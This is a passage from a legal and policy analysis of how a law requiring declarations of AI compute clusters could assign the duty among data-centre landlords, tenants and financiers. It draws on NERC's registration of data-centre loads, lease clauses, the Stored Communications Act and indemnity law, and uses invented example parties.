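Some regulators let companies transfer a duty, as long as the regulator knows about it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Power companies must register with NERC for each function they perform, such as owning a generator or operating a transmission line. Two kinds of agreement can change who is responsible for meeting a function's standards, according to *Organization Registration*, a guide from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that handle registration.

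In a joint registration, one organisation registers on behalf of its members or related companies and accepts all their responsibility for a function, including their reports. Groups of electricity cooperatives are a typical example. NERC's *Attachments to Supplement the RDA Filing*, which reproduces an older edition of its rules, states that the organisation registers "in lieu of" its members, so they don't need to register for that function themselves.

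In a coordinated registration, several companies register for the same function and divide its requirements among them. Each is fully responsible for its own part. The written agreement has to make the division clear.

The companies submit either type of agreement to the regional body, which checks that the agreement assigns the responsibilities properly and may ask for more information. NERC then lists accepted agreements on its public registry page, and the contact for a joint registration must report any changes. This is consistent with the rule about debts, because the regulator, like a creditor, has agreed to the party taking on the obligation.

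A compute law could use both forms. In the earlier example, the landlord could volunteer to declare the twenty small tenants' 160 chips and accept liability for them. This would be fairer than forcing the landlord to declare them, because the landlord could first insist on inspecting the racks. If A and B had linked their chips into one cluster, they could use a coordinated registration, in which each would be responsible for its own chips and one of them would report the link. At a site like Abilene, where Oracle and OpenAI might disagree about which of them the definition makes the operator, the two companies could propose an answer and ask the authority to record it.

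The authority should be able to refuse an agreement, and could reasonably do so if the new declarant had no access to the hardware, no office in the country or no assets. The original declarant would remain liable until the authority accepted the agreement, and should become liable again if it later lapsed. NERC's system doesn't prove that this would work for chips, because power companies are already known to their regulator, whereas many owners of small clusters would be dealing with one for the first time.

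### Whether NERC would register the landlord or the tenant

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has recently had to consider who is responsible for a data centre. Large data centres can disconnect from the grid moments after a disturbance. On 22 July 2026, after a fault on a power line in Virginia, demand on the PJM grid, which serves much of the eastern United States, fell by nearly 3,800 megawatts, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). Electricity customers have historically had no duty to register, as Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* explains, so NERC had to create a new category for them.

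NERC's first draft, in April 2026, had a single category, the "computational load entity", which Steptoe describes as "hosting" at least 1 megawatt of IT equipment within a larger electrical load. On 16 July, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file standards and registration criteria by the end of the year. In August, NERC (2026) replaced the single category with two, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. It also raised the thresholds, according to a comparison by Texas RE, the regional body for Texas.

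| | April draft | August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Computational load entity | Owner and operator |
| Minimum demand | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Minimum voltage of the connection | 60 kV | 100 kV |

The revised standards passed their final ballot in October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported on 2 December that NERC had submitted its proposal to FERC in November, so the proposal was not yet in force on that date.

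The August definitions in a presentation by NERC (2026) describe the owner as the entity that "owns and maintains" a computational load site and the operator as the entity that "operates" one. Neither definition mentions landlords or tenants.

The landlord of the model hall is probably the owner, because the hall's 160 megawatts are well above the threshold and the landlord maintains the building's electrical equipment. The finance company owns A's chips but doesn't maintain any equipment, so it would probably not have to register.

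The operator is harder to identify, because the landlord runs the power and cooling while A and B run the machines. The landlord seems the better candidate for two reasons. First, the threshold applies to the whole site. If running machines there were enough, a tenant with a single server could have to register as the operator of a 160-megawatt site. Second, many of the proposed duties concern the building's electrical systems. Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026) describes preliminary drafts that would require the operator to record how the site behaved during grid disturbances, review its electrical equipment settings and keep a trained employee on site during a grid event.

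The same drafts would also require information that tenants hold. The data-centre operator would have to report the amount or share of each type of IT equipment and its expected use, with updates at least every 13 months. The drafts didn't define the types, but the Uptime Institute recommended five, including AI training. If NERC adopted those categories and the landlord were the operator, the landlord would have to ask A and B what their machines were for, as European landlords have had to ask their tenants about servers.

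NERC's two kinds of agreement, coordinated and joint registration, might not help the landlord and A. Companies in a coordinated registration must be registered for the same function, so an owner and an operator could not use one to divide an operator's duties. A joint registration is for members or related entities, and an ordinary tenant is neither. A compute law that allowed registered agreements should specify that unrelated companies, including a landlord and its tenant, can make them.

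The NERC registry could give a compute authority a list of very large sites to check. It would not replace a register of clusters, because 50 megawatts can power about 39,000 H100s in eight-chip servers, some 2,450 times the MIRI threshold.

### What a landlord could obtain from its lease

Suppose a compute law made the landlord declare everything in the hall, including the chips, but gave it no new rights against its tenants. The landlord would have to rely on its leases. US securities law requires listed companies to file their material contracts, so some data-centre leases are public, although companies may black out certain sensitive terms. Leases vary a great deal. The table shows an invented lease for A's half of the hall, with the kinds of clauses common in commercial leases and hosting agreements.

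| Clause | What it gives the landlord | What the landlord still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Access: the landlord may enter for repairs and safety checks, with notice and an escort | A count of A's racks | The chips and serial numbers inside the servers |
| Equipment: A states the power, weight and cooling needs of what it installs | The power of each rack, and perhaps the server model | Serial numbers and later replacements |
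| Confidentiality: neither party reveals the other's information unless the law requires it | Freedom to report what it already knows | Facts that A never gave it |
| Compliance: each party obeys the laws that apply to it | A's cooperation, if the law gives A a duty | Any help, if the law names only the landlord |
| Change in law: the tenant pays for new legal requirements | Its costs | The data |
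| Subletting: A needs consent to sublet, but not to serve cloud customers | The name of any subtenant | The names of A's customers |

The access clause would help the landlord estimate how many chips A has. At four servers to a rack, A's 7,500 servers fill 1,875 racks, which a technician could count in a day. If the landlord assumed that every rack was full and every server held eight chips, it would get the correct total of 60,000. But A could object that the lease allows visits for repairs and safety, not for collecting information about its business.

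The exception in the confidentiality clause protects a landlord that reports a suspicious tenant only if the statute requires the report. If the statute merely permits it, the landlord may be in breach of its lease. Such clauses also often let a party disclose only the minimum that the law requires, and oblige it to warn the other party first. A statute should therefore list exactly which facts must be reported, and should forbid the warning where it could give a tenant time to move chips.

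The effect of the compliance clause depends on which company the statute names. If the statute names only the landlord, A complies by doing nothing, and Dietrich reported that large tenants in Europe have refused clauses that would require them to do more. If the statute also requires A to supply its chip count, a refusal breaches both the law and the lease, so the landlord gains a contractual right to the count without amending the lease.

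Even then, the landlord's remedies are weak. It could sue for damages, but the loss would be hard to measure, and winning wouldn't get the form completed. It could threaten to end the lease, but A rents half the hall, and finding a new tenant might take a long time.

Some of the other contracts would be more useful to a declarant. An equipment lease usually requires the company using the equipment to keep it at a stated address, report any move and allow inspections, because the finance company wants to be able to find it. The finance company could therefore get most of the hardware facts from A. A's contract with the developer would be less helpful, because a developer that regards its work as secret will agree to reveal as little as possible.

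Neither the landlord nor the finance company has a contract with the developer. A could promise to get the developer's answers for them, but if the developer refused, they would have a claim only against A.

### Testing the claim about customer records

Contracts also can't authorise a disclosure that a statute forbids. The US-China Business Council was largely right that the Stored Communications Act restricts what cloud providers can tell the government about their customers. The restriction, in section 2702 of Title 18 of the US Code, covers companies that store or process data for the public.

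But the Council dismissed the exceptions too quickly. One of them applies when the customer consents. A could solve the problem for new customers with an ordinary contract clause that makes consent to a compute declaration a condition of renting its chips. The clause would not help with an existing customer that refused to sign.

Legal process is also less of an obstacle than the Council implies. Under section 2703, a federal agency can use an administrative subpoena, without going to a judge, to obtain a customer's name, address, length and type of service, and means of payment. Another statute must authorise the agency to issue such subpoenas, but an implementing law could do that for the compute authority, which could then obtain most of the "customers" field. The authority would generally need a court order or consent to get more detailed records of how a customer used the chips.

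The prohibition also has limits that matter for the choice of declarant:

- A landlord that supplies only space and power provides neither storage nor processing, so it can name its tenants.
- A provider that rents all its machines to one developer under a negotiated contract could argue that it doesn't serve the public.
- The prohibition on disclosing records applies to US federal, state and local bodies. A may therefore give a customer's name to its landlord, unless a contract forbids it, even where it may not give that name to the authority.

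It would be better for Congress to expressly permit the disclosure of customer records than for a drafter to rely on the last point and send them through the landlord. Sending them that way would spread confidential information and invite a lawsuit over whether the landlord was acting for the government.

### Old leases, empty companies and fines

Contracts signed before the law will last a long time. In June 2025 Applied Digital, a data-centre landlord, announced two leases of about 15 years with the cloud provider CoreWeave, and that August another landlord, TeraWulf, announced ten-year agreements with Fluidstack. If a law passed in 2027, such contracts would still have most of their terms to run. The landlord could propose a new data clause, but the tenant would have no reason to accept it without getting something in return. Thousands of companies also could not renegotiate their contracts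 within the MIRI draft's 120 days.

The statute must therefore apply to existing contracts. In the United States, this is easier for Congress than for a state legislature, because the Constitution's Contracts Clause restricts state laws that impair existing contracts but doesn't apply to federal laws. A state could still require the data if it could show that the requirement was reasonable and served a significant public purpose.

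An indemnity also protects the landlord only if the company that gives it can pay. Data-centre tenants often sign through a subsidiary created for one site. If A is such a subsidiary and goes bankrupt, the landlord's claim for reimbursement will rank with those of A's other unsecured creditors. A cautious landlord would ask for a guarantee from A's parent company, a bank's letter of credit or insurance. In the TeraWulf deal, Google agreed to back $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations. A landlord with such a guarantee should check that it covers a claim over a false declaration as well as unpaid rent.

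A court may also refuse to enforce an indemnity for a fine, on the ground that a penalty deters nobody if someone else pays it. In the English case *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), a supermarket company tried to recover a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed for the offence. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the law had imposed the penalty on the company itself. In the United States, enforceability varies by state and can depend on whether the breach was deliberate.

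The second sentence of the Superfund clause permits indemnities for "any liability under this section", but it doesn't fully settle whether a company can pass on penalties. Most of that liability is for cleanup costs, which are a form of compensation. The section also allows punitive damages against someone who ignores an official order, and a court might hesitate to let a company pass those on. Liability under a compute law would mostly be fines, so the law should specify which indemnities it permits. It could allow them for honest mistakes and for the cost of correcting a filing, and prohibit them for a person who knowingly filed false information.

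### What the statute needs to provide

The liability clause can follow Superfund by keeping the declarant answerable to the authority whatever its contracts say, while letting the parties reimburse each other subject to the rule on false filings. The declarant's liability to the authority would change only under an agreement that the authority has accepted and recorded. Four more provisions would address the obstacles that contracts can't remove.

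The first is an override of confidentiality clauses. It could be worded as follows:

> A contract term has no effect to the extent that it would stop a person from disclosing a fact that this Act requires, or punish them for disclosing it, regardless of when the parties made the contract. A person who discloses such a fact to the authority or the declarant is not liable to anyone for doing so.

The words "or punish" are there because a lease might allow the landlord to report but let the tenant end the lease if it does. The override should cover only the facts the law lists, so a landlord that published A's customer list would still be in breach of its lease.

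Tenants will accept an override more readily if the recipient must keep the facts secret. A declarant should be allowed to use facts from a supplier only for the declaration. Suppliers should also be able to send sensitive facts directly to the authority, as with the reseller's customer list in the earlier example.

The second provision should give both the declarant and the authority the right to demand each listed fact from the party that holds it, whether or not they have a contract with that party. This right should include a physical count, with the tenant's escort present, to avoid disputes over whether a safety visit permits one.

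The third is express permission to disclose customer records, citing the Stored Communications Act by name. A general phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law" might be enough, but a cautious provider could wait for a court to confirm that. The permission should cover only the customer's identity, the number of chips rented, the dates and the estimated compute, and not code, training data or messages.

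The last provision protects a declarant whose supplier of facts lied. The EU derivatives rule on supplied details is similar in that it makes the client responsible for their accuracy. Superfund has a defence for someone who can prove that a third party alone caused the harm, that they themselves took due care, and that they guarded against foreseeable acts by the third party. But the defence is mostly unavailable if the third party's act was connected with a contract between the two. It would therefore be almost useless in a compute law, because nearly everyone who supplies facts to the declarant has a contract with it.

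A better version would drop the exclusion for contractual partners and keep the requirement of care. The declarant would have to prove that:

- the false fact was one that the statute required someone else to supply;
- it asked for the fact in time and compared the answer with its own records;
- it had no good reason to doubt the answer;
- it told the authority promptly when it learned the truth.

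The supplier that lied would be directly liable to the authority. Otherwise, the false statement would have consequences only under a private contract.

Suppose the developer tells A that its 45-day run on 60,000 chips will produce a translation model, but instead trains a model to design proteins. A cannot tell the two apart, so it is protected, and the authority pursues the developer. But if the developer falsely declares that 30,000 of the chips will stand idle, A's own meters will show them running at full load within hours. A then has good reason to doubt the figure, and if it files it anyway, it shares the liability.
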